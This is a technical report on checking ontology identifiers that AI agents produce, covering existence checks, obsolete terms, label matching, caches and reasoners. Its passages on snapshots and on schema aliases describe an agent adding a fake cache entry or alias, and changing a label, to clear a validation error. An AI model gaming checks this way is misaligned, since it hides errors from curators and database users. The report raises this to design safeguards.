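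Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, demonstrated the gap in *The open-world hole* by planting 418 invented terms in 300 sets of RDF data. All 300 sets passed validation against its hand-written shapes. This result is expected under the specification, since no shape covered the planted terms. The test does not show how often a project's shapes would miss terms that agents actually invent, and the consultancy was promoting its own checker.

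The title also misstates the cause. Invented terms get through because of what the shapes target, not because of the open-world assumption, which treats missing information as unknown rather than false. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus (2026), in *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies*, explain that OWL, the language of many ontologies, makes this assumption, but SHACL treats the data as complete. A project that blamed the open-world assumption might try to fix the problem by loading more data, which would not make the validator check `ex:location`.

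A separate lookup of every ontology identifier in the output, whichever field it is in, fixes this problem. LinkML's validator does not fully do this either. In data records, it checks only the fields that the schema ties to a set of ontology terms, so an identifier in a free-text comment goes unchecked. A separate command can extract pairs of identifiers and labels from text, but only if they follow a pattern that the project specifies.

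### Obsolete and merged terms

Ontologies rarely delete a term, because old records would then contain identifiers that nobody could interpret. The OBO Foundry, a group of biomedical ontologies that includes GO and HPO, has a *Principle* on the stability of term meaning, which requires a term to always refer to the same things. If a new definition would change what a term refers to, the developers must create a new term with a new identifier, and may need to withdraw the old one. They may also withdraw a term because its definition is too vague, people keep misusing it, or research has shown that the thing it refers to does not exist.

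To withdraw a term, the developers must mark it as obsolete, add the word "obsolete" to the front of its label and remove its logical relations to other terms, including its parents. They should also direct users to an alternative, and there are two ways to do this. The field `replaced_by` gives an exact replacement, while `consider` suggests one or more terms that might fit. The Ontology for Biomedical Investigations, for example, merged a narrowly defined laboratory test into another term, and the old entry includes these lines:

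```
id:           OBI:0001574
is_obsolete:  true
replaced_by:  OBI:0001544
```

OBI:0001574 is obsolete, but it passes a basic existence check because the lookup still returns a label. The program must also read the obsolete mark. LinkML's validator does this and reports obsolete terms separately from nonexistent ones, which helps an agent choose the right repair. The agent can often find the correct term directly from an obsolete one, but a nonexistent identifier doesn't indicate which term the agent meant.

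In some of the files that GO and HPO publish, a merged term's identifier is listed as an alternative identifier of the surviving term. A program that reads only the main identifiers in such a file will wrongly report the merged one as invented.

A branch restriction offers some protection even if the existence check ignores obsolete marks. An obsolete term has no parents, so it is not below "biological process" or any other term. According to LinkML, OLS returns an empty response when the validator requests the ancestors of an obsolete term.

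An ontology may mark a current term as not for annotation because it keeps the term only to complete its hierarchy. LinkML's validator reports such terms as errors by default, but it needs their synonyms to recognise them. When it cannot read the synonyms, it prints a note that it skipped the check, and the run can still pass.

#### When a program can make the replacement

A `consider` suggestion always needs a decision. For example, if an ontology withdraws a term that covered two conditions and suggests a term for each, the agent or a curator has to go back to the source text to find out which condition the patient had. The OBO Foundry recommends that developers suggest alternatives but does not require it, so some obsolete terms have none.

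When an obsolete identifier has an exact replacement, a program can usually substitute it without any judgement. The program should first confirm that the field allows the replacement and that the replacement is current, since ontologies sometimes withdraw replacements too. It must also update the label.

Replacing an obsolete identifier with its successor is correct only if the writer meant the old term, but an agent may have recalled the old identifier by mistake. If an agent writes OBI:0001574 beside the name of an unrelated test, for example, automatic replacement would change it to OBI:0001544, a valid and current identifier, and overwrite the label that showed the error. The program should therefore compare the agent's label with those of the old and new terms before it changes anything, and leave the record alone if neither matches.

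#### Why models suggest withdrawn terms

Born and colleagues found obsolete terms among the identifiers that models recalled from memory, as one would expect if recall depends on how often an identifier appears in the training text. When an ontology withdraws a term, existing papers and web pages still contain its identifier. A term used for fifteen years may appear in the training text far more often than a replacement introduced last year, and a replacement introduced after the training data were collected will not appear at all.

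The problem should be worse for models with older training data and for ontologies that withdraw many terms. A project can get a rough idea of how quickly a stored copy of its ontology goes out of date by comparing two releases a year apart and counting the identifiers marked obsolete only in the later one. This count varies from year to year.

### Fixed snapshots and live sources

An existence check can run against a snapshot, which is a stored copy from a fixed date, or against the live ontology. They give different answers whenever the ontology has changed since the snapshot:

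| Change since the snapshot | Result with the snapshot | Result with the live source |
|---|---|---|
| The ontology added a term | Rejects the new term, a false alarm | Accepts it |
| The ontology withdrew a term | Accepts the withdrawn term | Reports it as obsolete |
| The ontology changed a label | Accepts the old label and rejects the new one | Accepts the new label and rejects the old one |

The last row is the main reason DisMech uses stored labels. The Monarch Initiative, the organisation behind DisMech, explains in *Ontology Term Caches* that if HPO renamed a symptom, a live check would fail disease records that nobody had touched. Live checks could also give two developers different results for the same file. With stored labels, the team chooses when to update, reviews the changes and corrects the affected records at the same time.

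DisMech's snapshot is a cache of the terms that the validator has already looked up, not a full copy of each ontology. It therefore lacks every term that the project has not used before, however old, whereas a full copy made in January would lack only terms added after January. LinkML's *Caching* describes an offline mode in which the validator uses only the cache and reports every term outside it as an error. For an agent describing a disease that is new to the database, many of those errors would be false alarms.

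DisMech avoids this by looking up any term that is not in the cache. It can therefore check new terms, but the results are reproducible only for terms that someone has used before. The lookups first used full local copies of the ontologies, which can be large. The copy of ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. The Monarch Initiative has since switched the validator to looking up single terms at OLS for ChEBI, GO and several other ontologies. This avoids the download, but checks of new terms now depend on an outside service.

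Withdrawn terms are harder to detect. The cache records only an identifier, a label and the lookup date, so if a project cached a term in 2025 and the ontology withdrew it in 2026, the stored entry does not show that the term is obsolete. Refreshing the labels should reveal the change, because the new label will begin with "obsolete" and no longer match the existing records, but only if the ontology follows this naming rule. A 2024 report on the OBO Foundry dashboard listed 5,068 violations of the rule in the NCI Thesaurus, a large vocabulary of cancer terms. Reading the obsolete mark directly is more reliable.

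LinkML recommends snapshots for most uses on the grounds that consistent results matter more than current ones. That is right for deciding whether to accept a change to a database, but a snapshot alone is a poor basis for correcting an agent. If an agent searches OLS and finds a suitable term that the ontology added last week, a validator using last year's copy will report the term as nonexistent, and the agent may replace the best term with a worse one. Looking up any identifier missing from the snapshot in the live source would prevent this. If the live source has the term, the snapshot needs updating and the agent can keep the term.

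An agent may also be able to edit the snapshot. DisMech keeps its cache as plain text files in the same repository as its records, and under its guidelines, contributors should not edit those files by hand. An agent trying to clear a "not found" error could add a line for GO:9999999, and an offline check would then accept the term. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since adding a missing entry is an ordinary way to fix a software error. Keeping the snapshot where the agent cannot write to it removes the risk. If the agent needs write access, the project can rebuild the cache from the ontology before accepting the agent's work.

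## Checking the identifier against its label

Suppose an agent reads about a child with poor muscle tone and writes this:

```
term:
  id:     HP:0001324
  label:  Hypotonia
```

If an agent labels HP:0001324 as hypotonia, the identifier passes an existence check because it exists and is current, but its label in HPO is "Muscle weakness". Hypotonia is low resistance in the muscles when someone else moves the limb, whereas muscle weakness is an inability to exert normal force, and either can occur without the other. A database that kept only the identifier would record the wrong symptom. The DisMech team uses this pair in *Agentic Biomedical Curation* as an example of a mistake it calls "both common and dangerous".

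A label check catches the mistake by looking up the identifier's official label and comparing it with the label in the record, so the agent has to write both. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails* requires this for all AI-generated ontology references. The identifier must also exist, and the label must match the one in the ontology. In LinkML's example of a mismatch, the label in the record is "DNA binding", but the official label for GO:0005515 is "protein binding". AI4Curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant* uses the same example and extends the rule to genes, which are checked by symbol (HGNC:1100 with BRCA1), and to chemicals, which are checked by name (CHEBI:15377 with water). According to LinkML's *Gallery*, several public projects already apply the rule, including a review of gene annotations and a knowledge base on micronutrients.

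The rule depends on each label belonging to only one term. If two terms shared a label, a record could pair it with either identifier and pass the check. *OntoSpreadEd*, which describes an editor for building ontologies, notes that the OBO Foundry's principles require unique labels, so identifiers and labels correspond one to one.

According to LinkML's *Validation Types*, a schema can declare which field holds the label, and otherwise the validator looks for a field named `label`. A project that stores labels in an undeclared field called `name` would therefore get no label check.

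### Why existence is too weak a test

If a model made up HPO identifiers by choosing seven digits at random, checking whether each identifier exists would catch almost all of the fabrications, because only 0.19% of the possible numbers belong to a term.

But real identifiers are clustered. In the data that Hier and colleagues analysed, 34% of HPO identifiers, or about 6,460, began with three zeros. Only 10,000 seven-digit numbers begin that way, so a number picked at random from that range would match a real term about 65% of the time. A model that has learned what HPO identifiers usually look like will often produce a real one by accident.

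The model errors that Bombieri and colleagues collected were far from random guesses. A random number would have been a real GO identifier 0.43% of the time, but GPT-4's wrong answers were real identifiers more than 200 times as often.

These wrong identifiers also tended to belong to terms similar to the correct ones. Bombieri and colleagues measured similarity by dividing the number of words two labels share by the number of distinct words across both labels. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of four words, for a score of 0.5. The average score between the correct label and the label of GPT-4's wrong answer was 0.34 on GO, but only 0.03 on Uberon and 0.01 on ICD-10. A curator who skims a list of GO labels could easily miss such a substitution, but a program that compares whole labels catches it because one different word is enough for a mismatch.

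Other studies found many errors that an existence check would miss. *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* reports an "insignificant number" of nonexistent HPO identifiers when models looked for symptoms in text, although the models returned many wrong terms. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* reports that ChatGPT, when asked for the identifier of "Vascular dilatation", returned a term called "Arterial dilation" with the identifier HP:0012824. HPO has no term by that name, and HP:0012824 is the identifier for "Severity", so a label check would catch the error.

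Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, showed ChatGPT-4o 27 photographs of patients with rare diseases and asked for the most obvious HPO terms with their identifiers. Of the 117 terms it gave, 67 had the wrong identifier, and 40 had names that the researchers could not find in HPO. The two groups presumably overlap, because a name that is not in HPO cannot have a correct identifier. They must overlap for the smaller of the study's two Llama models, which gave 62 wrong identifiers and 26 invented names among 63 terms. If all 40 of ChatGPT's invented names are among its 67 errors, the other 27 errors were real names with the wrong identifier. A label check should have flagged all 67, but we don't know how many an existence check would have caught, because Zhong and colleagues did not report how many of the wrong identifiers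 existed.

### Are two facts harder to fake than one?

LinkML argues that the rule "dramatically reduces hallucinations" because a model must get two interdependent facts right at once. It gives no measurements, and whether the argument holds depends on where the agent got the identifier and label.

#### Pairs recalled from memory

An agent annotating ataxia might wrongly write HP:0001250, the identifier for seizures. This error would pass a label check only if the agent also wrote "Seizure" as the label, but it is much more likely to write "Ataxia" because the source text is about ataxia. To match the label to the wrong identifier, the model would have to produce the term from its identifier, and models are bad at this. Pericharla and colleagues found that GPT-4o could name no HPO terms and few GO terms from their identifiers. They suggest this is because papers usually print the name before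 the identifier, so models learn the link mainly in that direction.

This weakness makes the label check stronger, because a model that cannot interpret its own identifiers cannot adjust the label to match a wrong identifier. The check should therefore work best on HPO and slightly less well on GO. Asking for the label first may help further, because the agent then has no identifier to match the label to.

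A model that recalls every HPO name but only 8.8% of the identifiers, which was GPT-4o's rate, will still get only 8.8% of the pairs right under this rule. But a program can now recognise and reject nearly all of the other 91.2%.

#### Pairs copied from a search result

An agent that searches an ontology usually gets the identifier and the label in the same line of the results. Copying both is hardly more difficult than copying one, so the argument about two facts no longer applies. The check can still find copying errors, such as a lost digit or an identifier from one line with the label from the next, but it cannot show whether the agent chose the right line.

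Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, measured the choice separately. They gave 33 models a search engine's results for 437 clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese and asked each model to select a code from a classification used in primary care. Most models almost always returned valid codes. The researchers scored the choices by F1, which penalises both wrong selections and missed answers and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o without search results scored 0.43, always taking the first search result scored 0.80, and the best model scored 0.87. Even on the phrases for which the search had found a relevant code, the best score was 0.89.

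Their example of chest pain shows how a valid code can still be wrong. The classification has separate codes for pain from the heart (K01), pain from muscles and bones (L04), pain from the airways (R01) and unspecified pain (A11). An agent could copy any of the four with its correct label and pass the check. The models in this test date from early 2025 or before, but the newer models that Song and colleagues tested also chose the wrong term for about one HPO phrase in eight.

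The agents that Balhoff and Lapp tested looked up terms in the ontology files and ran a validator that compared identifiers with labels. They were told to correct their output until the validator found no errors. Their annotations still differed from the gold standard, and by more than the best human curator's did. Not every difference is a mistake, since the human curators also disagreed with one another, but a label check could not have found the differences that were mistakes.

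#### Identifiers filled in by a program

A project can also have the agent write only a name and let a program look up the identifier. *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* describes a tool that does this. For 100 random GO terms, GPT-3.5 gave 3 correct identifiers alone and 98 with the tool. This is better than letting the model guess and catching the errors afterwards. But an identifier looked up from a label will always match that label, so passing the label check is no evidence that the annotation is right.

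### A worked example with 1,000 records

The example below follows 1,000 records through both checks, first for an agent that recalls GO identifiers from memory and then for one that copies them from search results. The rates for memory are GPT-4's in the test by Bombieri and colleagues: 12.7% of identifiers correct, and 7.63% of the wrong ones nonexistent. Three figures are assumptions:

- The agent picks the wrong concept for 100 of the 1,000 phrases, however it gets the identifier.
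- It always writes the official label of the concept it picked.
- It makes no copying errors.

| | From memory | Copied from search results |
|---|---|---|
| Right concept with its own identifier | 114 | 900 |
| Wrong concept with its own identifier | 13 | 100 |
| Nonexistent identifier | 67 | 0 |
| Real identifier that belongs to another term | 806 | 0 |
| **Flagged by the existence check** | 67 | 0 |
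| **Flagged by the label check** | 806 | 0 |
| **Accepted** | 127 | 1,000 |
| **Wrong among the accepted** | 13 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

The agent working from memory produced 886 wrong records. The existence check alone catches 67 of them (7.6%), and the two checks together catch 873 (98.5%). Neither check catches any of the 100 wrong records from the agent that copies.

Yet the accepted records are equally reliable in both columns. Suppose that the agent picks the wrong concept in a share q of cases and recalls the right identifier for a concept in a share r. The checks then accept a share r of all records, and a share q × r is both wrong and accepted. The share of accepted records that are wrong is therefore q, whatever the value of r. The checks remove all errors of recall but do not change the rate of wrong choices. The advantage of searching is that it yields 900 correct records instead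 of 114.

When the agent recalls identifiers from memory, more than 10% of accepted records could be wrong. If it tends to choose broader and more common terms than it should, it will also be more likely to remember their identifiers. If we also assume that it remembers the identifiers for 25% of the wrong concepts, 25 wrong records would pass along with the 114 correct ones, and 18% of the accepted records would be wrong.

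Assigning too broad a term is a common mistake. *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations* analyses 105 errors by the best system in a competition to find HPO terms in clinical notes. In 45 of them, the system found the right words but assigned the wrong term. The most frequent category of error, with 21 cases, was a term broader than the annotated one. Each of these terms would pass a label check if the system wrote it with its own label.

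### What a mismatch does and does not reveal

A mismatch shows that the identifier and label do not belong together, but not which is wrong. LinkML gives the example of GO:0007049, "cell cycle", in a record that labels it "DNA repair". The validator prints both labels. An agent can clear the error by finding the identifier for DNA repair, or simply by changing the label to "cell cycle". If the source text was about DNA repair, the second change leaves the record wrong, and the validator can no longer detect it. The agent should go back to the source text before it changes either field.

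The wording of the message could add to the confusion. In LinkML's guide to this example, "Expected" comes before the label that the agent wrote, but in the guide with the protein-binding example, it comes before the label from the ontology. A project should check which form its version prints and explain it in the agent's instructions.

The same guide shows the mismatch as a warning, while other LinkML documentation lists label mismatches for configured ontologies as errors. Either one fails the run by default. But according to LinkML, a project can set the validator to fail only on errors, and a mismatch reported as a warning would then not block the record.

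### Exact, normalised and synonym matching

A label check must also define when two labels count as the same. DisMech requires an exact match, the strictest option and the easiest to explain, but this rejects correct records over trivial differences. For example, GO's top term for processes is labelled "biological_process", with an underscore, so an agent that writes "biological process" would fail the check.

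Normalised matching removes such differences before the comparison. When LinkML's validator checks the terms in a schema, it converts both labels to lower case, treats underscores as spaces and reduces repeated spaces to one. "Muscle_Weakness" and "Muscle weakness" then both become "muscle weakness". This is safe for most ontologies, where two labels seldom differ only in capitals or spacing. Gene symbols are an exception because, by convention, BRCA1 is the human gene and Brca1 the mouse gene, with different identifiers. If an agent writes the human identifier beside "Brca1", normalised matching misses the possible confusion of species that exact matching would flag.

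Neither method accepts synonyms, and an agent may well write one. OBO Academy, a training project for ontology developers, notes that the disease ontology Mondo uses "cancer" as its label and "malignant neoplasm" as a synonym, while the NCI Thesaurus does the opposite. An agent that pairs the name from one with the identifier from the other will fail an exact check, although both refer to the same disease. In the worked example, assuming one label in twenty is a synonym, exact matching would reject about 6 of the 114 correct records written from memory.

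A program can reduce these false alarms by accepting synonyms, but only some kinds are safe. Ontologies distinguish exact synonyms, which mean the same as the label, from broad, narrow and related ones, which do not. Not all tumors are cancers, so a program that accepted "tumor" as a related synonym of "cancer" could allow a benign tumor to be recorded in the database as malignant.

Even an exact synonym can belong to more than one term. OBO Academy's *Synonym Validation* gives the example of "ASD", which can stand for atrial septal defect (a hole in the heart) or autism spectrum disorder. If an agent writes the heart defect's identifier beside "ASD" for a patient with autism, synonym matching accepts the record. The table compares the three methods.

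| Identifier and label in the record | Exact | Normalised | Exact synonyms also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO:0007049, "cell cycle" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| GO:0007049, "Cell_Cycle" | False alarm | Accepts | Accepts |
| GO:0007049, "cell division cycle" | False alarm | False alarm | Accepts |
| GO:0007049, "DNA repair" | Catches the error | Catches the error | Catches the error |
| Atrial septal defect, "ASD", for a patient with autism | Catches the error | Catches the error | Misses the error |

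*PhenoTagger* (2020) reports that only 0.05% of HPO synonyms belong to several terms. One is "ear anomaly", which HPO listed for both the ear as a whole (HP:0000598) and the outer ear (HP:0000356). Shared disease abbreviations are a greater risk. Mondo's quality check for duplicate synonyms deliberately ignores abbreviations, because its developers consider it acceptable for "SMS" to mean both stiff-person syndrome and Smith-Magenis syndrome.

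A reasonable compromise is to accept an exact synonym only if it belongs to a single term and is not an abbreviation. The program can then replace the synonym with the official label, so the stored records still pass an exact check.

A LinkML schema can list a permitted value with its own name, a GO identifier and one or more aliases, such as "DNA synthesis" for DNA replication (GO:0006260). LinkML takes these aliases from the schema, not from the ontology, and the check passes if any of the listed names matches the ontology's label. An agent that can edit the schema could therefore clear a mismatch by adding the ontology's label as an alias, even if the identifier is wrong.

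### When an ontology renames a term

When an ontology renames a term without changing its meaning, exact matching against the new label rejects existing records whose identifiers are still correct. Normalised matching helps if only the capitals or spacing changed. Synonym matching often accepts the old label, because developers commonly keep it as an exact synonym.

The Monarch Initiative uses stored labels for DisMech, which postpones these failures until the next update. Even after the project has corrected its files, new records can have the same problem, because an agent working from memory may keep writing an old label, just as it may keep writing a withdrawn identifier.

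A renamed term and a wrong identifier produce the same error message, but a program can often distinguish them by checking an older release of the ontology. If the label matched the identifier there, the term was renamed, and the program can update the label without querying the agent. If the label never matched the identifier, someone has to read the source text.

### A separate field for the agent's own wording

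Sometimes the best available term is broader than what the source describes. If the record has only one field for a name, the agent must either drop the detail or alter the label, which then fails the check. DisMech avoids this with a second field, `preferred_term`, which holds the name that readers see:

```
preferred_term:  muscle weakness that began after a viral infection
term:
  id:     HP:0001324
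  label:  Muscle weakness
```

The label must match HPO exactly, while the display name can be more specific or use different words. This removes an incentive to alter the label, but the label check does not catch errors in the display name. An agent could write "Hypotonia" as the display name above a correctly labelled term for muscle weakness. Any program that used the identifier would then count muscle weakness where readers saw hypotonia.

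A further comparison could catch the clearest cases by searching the ontology for the display name and raising a warning if it is the label or an exact synonym of a term other than the one the identifier refers to. This would flag "Hypotonia" paired with the identifier for "Muscle weakness", and "Insomnia" paired with the identifier for "Sleep disturbance". In the second case, the agent has kept the right words but chosen the identifier of a broader term, although HPO has a term for insomnia.

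## Checking terms against the ontology's rules

If an agent writes GO:0005634 and its label, "nucleus", in a field for biological processes, the record passes the existence and label checks, even though a nucleus is part of the cell, not a process. A program can find this error only by using the relations between terms. Ontologies also contain rules about which things a relation may connect, which categories can overlap and which species can have a given structure.

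### Branch restrictions

A branch restriction allows a field to hold only terms below a named parent. In a LinkML schema, a project names the parent and the relation to follow:

```
BiologicalProcessEnum:
  reachable_from:
    source_ontology: sqlite:obo:go
    source_nodes:
      - GO:0008150
    relationship_types:
      - rdfs:subClassOf
    include_self: true
```

GO:0008150 is "biological_process", the top term of its branch. The validator collects every term that is a kind of biological process, directly or indirectly, which gives 29,688 terms in LinkML's example. The list includes "cell cycle" but not "nucleus", so the validator reports an error for "nucleus".

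Two of these settings can let unsuitable terms pass. With `include_self` on, an agent that cannot find a suitable term can write "biological_process" itself, which passes but tells the reader almost nothing. The choice of relation also matters because the full version of GO has "part of" relations that cross between its branches, and a project that followed those as well could let molecular functions into a field meant for processes.

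The 29,688 permitted terms are well over half of GO, so even a GO term picked at random would usually pass. Wrong terms that resemble the right one are even more likely to pass. For example, "heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" are both processes, and in HPO both ataxia and seizures are abnormalities of the nervous system. Requiring a narrower parent would catch more errors, but it would also reject correct terms that the ontology's developers put elsewhere.

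### Domain, range and disjointness

Other rules apply to statements that connect two things. A domain rule limits what can have a given property, and a range rule limits what the property's value can be. A disjointness rule declares that two classes share no members.

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) illustrates these rules with a small invented ontology. In it, only people have birth dates and birthplaces, a birthplace must be a place, and no person is a city. An agent answers questions about Dublin by writing database queries, and a program tests each query against the rules.

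| Question | What the agent's query requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Caught: Dublin is a city, and cities have no birth dates |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | False alarm: the query is right, but the ontology does not declare a "population" property |
| Who founded Dublin? | Everyone born in Dublin | Miss: people are born in places, so the query breaks no rule |

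Software for the ontology language OWL uses a domain rule to infer facts rather than to test data. It would conclude from "Dublin has a birth date" that Dublin is a person, and only the disjointness rule would make that a contradiction. Most checkers are stricter and require the data to state already that the subject is a person. This catches errors even where nobody has declared the classes disjoint, but it also rejects a correct statement about a person whom the data doesn't list as one.

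Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, applied such rules to 39,964 statements that a language model had extracted from 2,000 climate papers. A program compared each statement with a list of 35 permitted combinations of subject type, relation and object type. In one of their examples, the climate model CESM2 uses CAM6 as its atmospheric component. If the language model instead makes CESM2 a component of CAM6, the program rejects the statement because a component cannot contain a whole model.

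The program removed 11,050 statements, but Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 93.4% of them correct. On a sample, Gemini had agreed with the majority of three human annotators 97.7% of the time. Removing the statements raised the share of correct ones only from 94.05% to 94.29%. By these figures, the rules removed about 30% of the wrong statements and 27% of the correct ones, so they were only slightly more likely to remove a wrong statement than a correct one.

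Acharya and colleagues used the rules to keep out statements that their database had no place for, rather than to find false ones. A separate language-model check removed most of the errors. Still, some of the losses of correct statements look avoidable. One paper correctly stated that the climate model MRI-CGCM3 produces a wind variable. The program rejected this because the list allowed only a component of a model to produce a variable, although the team's written definition of the relation allows either a model or a component.

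### Automated reasoning

A domain check applies one rule to one statement. A reasoner is a program that combines many rules and works out what follows from them. Its main use in checking is to find unsatisfiable classes, which can never have a member.

*Uberon, an integrative multi-species anatomy ontology* gives an example that a label check would miss. Uberon has a term "tibia" for the shin bone, and the fruit-fly anatomy ontology has a term "tibia" for a segment of an insect's leg. Suppose that someone places the insect term below the Uberon one because the labels match. The reasoner then has these facts:

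1. Every Uberon tibia is a bone.
2. Only vertebrates have bones.
3. The insect tibia occurs in fruit flies.
4. Fruit flies are not vertebrates.

The insect tibia would have to be a bone, and so belong to a vertebrate, while also belonging to a fly. Nothing can meet both conditions, so the class is unsatisfiable and the reasoner reports it. The fourth fact is obvious to a person, but the reasoner can use it only if it is stated explicitly. The Cell Ontology's developers therefore use a version of the species classification that declares neighbouring groups to be disjoint, as described in *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*.

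GO has long used rules that limit which species a term can apply to. *Formalization of taxon-based constraints to detect inconsistencies in annotation and ontology development* (Deegan, Dimmer and Mungall, 2010) turned facts such as "only mammals lactate" and "only eukaryotes have mitochondria" into rules that a program could apply. A rule on one term also covers every term below it in the ontology. According to *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve*, the first use of these rules led to the correction of about 1.6 million wrong annotations.

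What remains after such a clean-up is more mixed. Tawfiq, Kulmanov and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations*, examined the GO annotations of six well-studied bacteria. For each species they collected the species rules attached to all its GO terms and asked a reasoner called ELK whether any organism could satisfy them all. Two of the six passed. The conflicts in the other four had three kinds of cause:

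- One annotation was probably wrong. It placed a protein of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in the pellicle, a structure that GO rules out for bacteria, and the paper it cited did not mention a pellicle.
- One rule was too strict. GO limited a way of regulating genes to viruses, although *E. coli* also uses it.
- Some annotations were correct but described events in another organism. A protein of *Helicobacter pylori*, for example, suppresses the T cells of the person it infects, and bacteria have no T cells.

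ELK can list the statements behind each contradiction, which helps a curator tell these cases apart. An agent given only the message "violates a species rule" might delete the correct annotation of *H. pylori*.

#### What a reasoner needs

Reasoners differ in which rules they can use, and HermiT handles a wide range. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) uses it to check, among other things, that numeric limits are consistent. For example, a schema cannot require a trip to last at least one day and also allow zero days. But HermiT can need a lot of memory. In *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave it 400 gigabytes and it still did not finish, so they used ELK, which is faster but cannot process "not". To express "not in bacteria", Tawfiq and colleagues had to create a stand-in class and declare it disjoint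 with bacteria.

Feng and colleagues had language models write definitions for ontology terms and turn them into formal statements, for example, that one structure is part of another. For each term, their program removed the existing entry from the ontology, inserted the new one and ran the reasoner. It counted only the new terms that were unsatisfiable and ignored existing contradictions.

A reasoner can find a contradiction only where the ontology has rules that a statement could violate. In the Disease Ontology, only 26 of 11,454 current terms were involved in strong constraints such as disjointness. The reasoner found no contradictions in the models' work there, whereas in the Uberon tests it found them in up to 3% of terms. The lack of contradictions for diseases is therefore weak evidence that the models' statements were right.

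An ontology with too many contradictions is also a problem. When Balhoff and Lapp merged four ontologies to score their agents' anatomical descriptions, they found 532 unsatisfiable classes and removed the disjointness rules. Their validator had no reasoning step, but they suggest adding one that rejects any unsatisfiable expression. That step would find little without disjointness rules, but if the rules were restored, it would reject every expression that requires one of the 532 classes, because nothing can be part of a structure that cannot exist. Someone would have to repair the merged ontology before the step could be useful.

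Projects that validate their data with SHACL usually need to run a reasoner separately. Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt (2026), in *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere*, note that SHACL validators are required to handle only subclass relationships, where one class is a kind of another. For example, if a shape requires every person to have a name, and the ontology defines `studentName` as a kind of name, a basic validator would reject a student record that has only `studentName`. Their tool avoids this by rewriting the shape to accept either property.

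### A test on agents' database queries

Orzechowski and colleagues measured how well ontology rules detect agents' actual mistakes. They asked seven models 210 questions about UniProt, a large protein database, three times each. The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models from other developers. Each agent wrote queries in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF, and the researchers compared its final answer with one they had fixed in advance. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 came with a query that the checks could examine, and 15.5% of those answers were wrong.

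The agents made some kinds of mistakes too rarely to study, so the team also introduced faults into correct queries. This produced 9,753 faulty queries with changed answers, which the team compared with 3,630 correct controls.

They took the rules from several ontologies. UniProt publishes the curated one. The data-derived one is an automatic summary of which classes and properties occur together in the database at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote others from a similar summary, for less than a dollar each. For three of these, the researchers masked the names so that the model could not simply recall UniProt's own ontology.

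The table also includes two checks that use no ontology. One flags any query that returns nothing. The other is a language-model judge that reads the question, the query, the results and the answer.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags on wrong answers | Introduced faults flagged | Correct controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
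| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 30% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Opus 5.5, version 1 | 6.7% | 3.2% | 28% | 54.5% | 1.2% |
| Opus 5.5, version 2 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 19% | 57.1% | 6.3% |
| Opus 5.5, version 3 | 43.4% | 24.3% | 25% | 69.6% | 29.4% |
| Opus 5.5, masked names (three versions) | 5.0% | 1.8% | 34% | 55.2–56.4% | 1.2–1.3% |
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Language-model judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31% | 98.0–98.7% | 11.4–11.6% |

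On real answers, the curated ontology was hardly better than chance. Of its flags, 17.1% fell on wrong answers, compared with the 15.5% expected from random flagging, which is the share of all answers that were wrong. The difference of 1.6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.3 to 6.3. The data-derived and masked ontologies raised far fewer false alarms, and their flags were about twice as likely to be correct, but they missed more than nine in ten wrong answers.

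The result was worse for the most accurate agents. The curated ontology flagged 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's correct answers and 7.1% of its wrong ones, although the second figure is uncertain because Sonnet made fewer than 30 mistakes.

The same model wrote all three unmasked ontologies from the same instructions, yet version 3 flagged several times as many answers as the others. A project that has a model write its rules should therefore test each version before using it.

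#### Why introduced faults are easier to catch

Every ontology did much better on the introduced faults than on real mistakes. Most introduced faults make a query return nothing, whereas agents' wrong queries nearly always return something plausible. An agent that gets an empty result can see that something is wrong and try again before it answers. Flagging empty results caught 79.2% of the introduced faults, more than any single ontology did, with no false alarms. It caught 2.5% of the mistakes in real answers.

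The rates also depend heavily on the type of fault:

| Introduced fault | Query returned nothing | Curated ontology | Data-derived ontology | Masked ontologies (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Swap for an item of a different type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Swap for a value of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

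Looking up each identifier in the database would have caught all the invented ones, because they were chosen to be absent from it. Swapping a value for another of the same type, such as one species for another, breaks no rule about types. Neither does changing a query's meaning, such as by replacing the minimum with the maximum. A check that flagged queries at random, as often as the curated ontology did, would have caught nearly half of each of these two kinds of error.

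The data-derived ontology's lead on swaps between types is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers chose the replacements from the same database summary that the ontology contains. The lead came from swaps between distantly related items, and the ontology's 1.3-point advantage on closely related ones could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for its lower false-alarm rate on the controls, which was 8.6 points below the curated ontology's. But the test favoured it there too, because its rules come from the data that the correct queries use.

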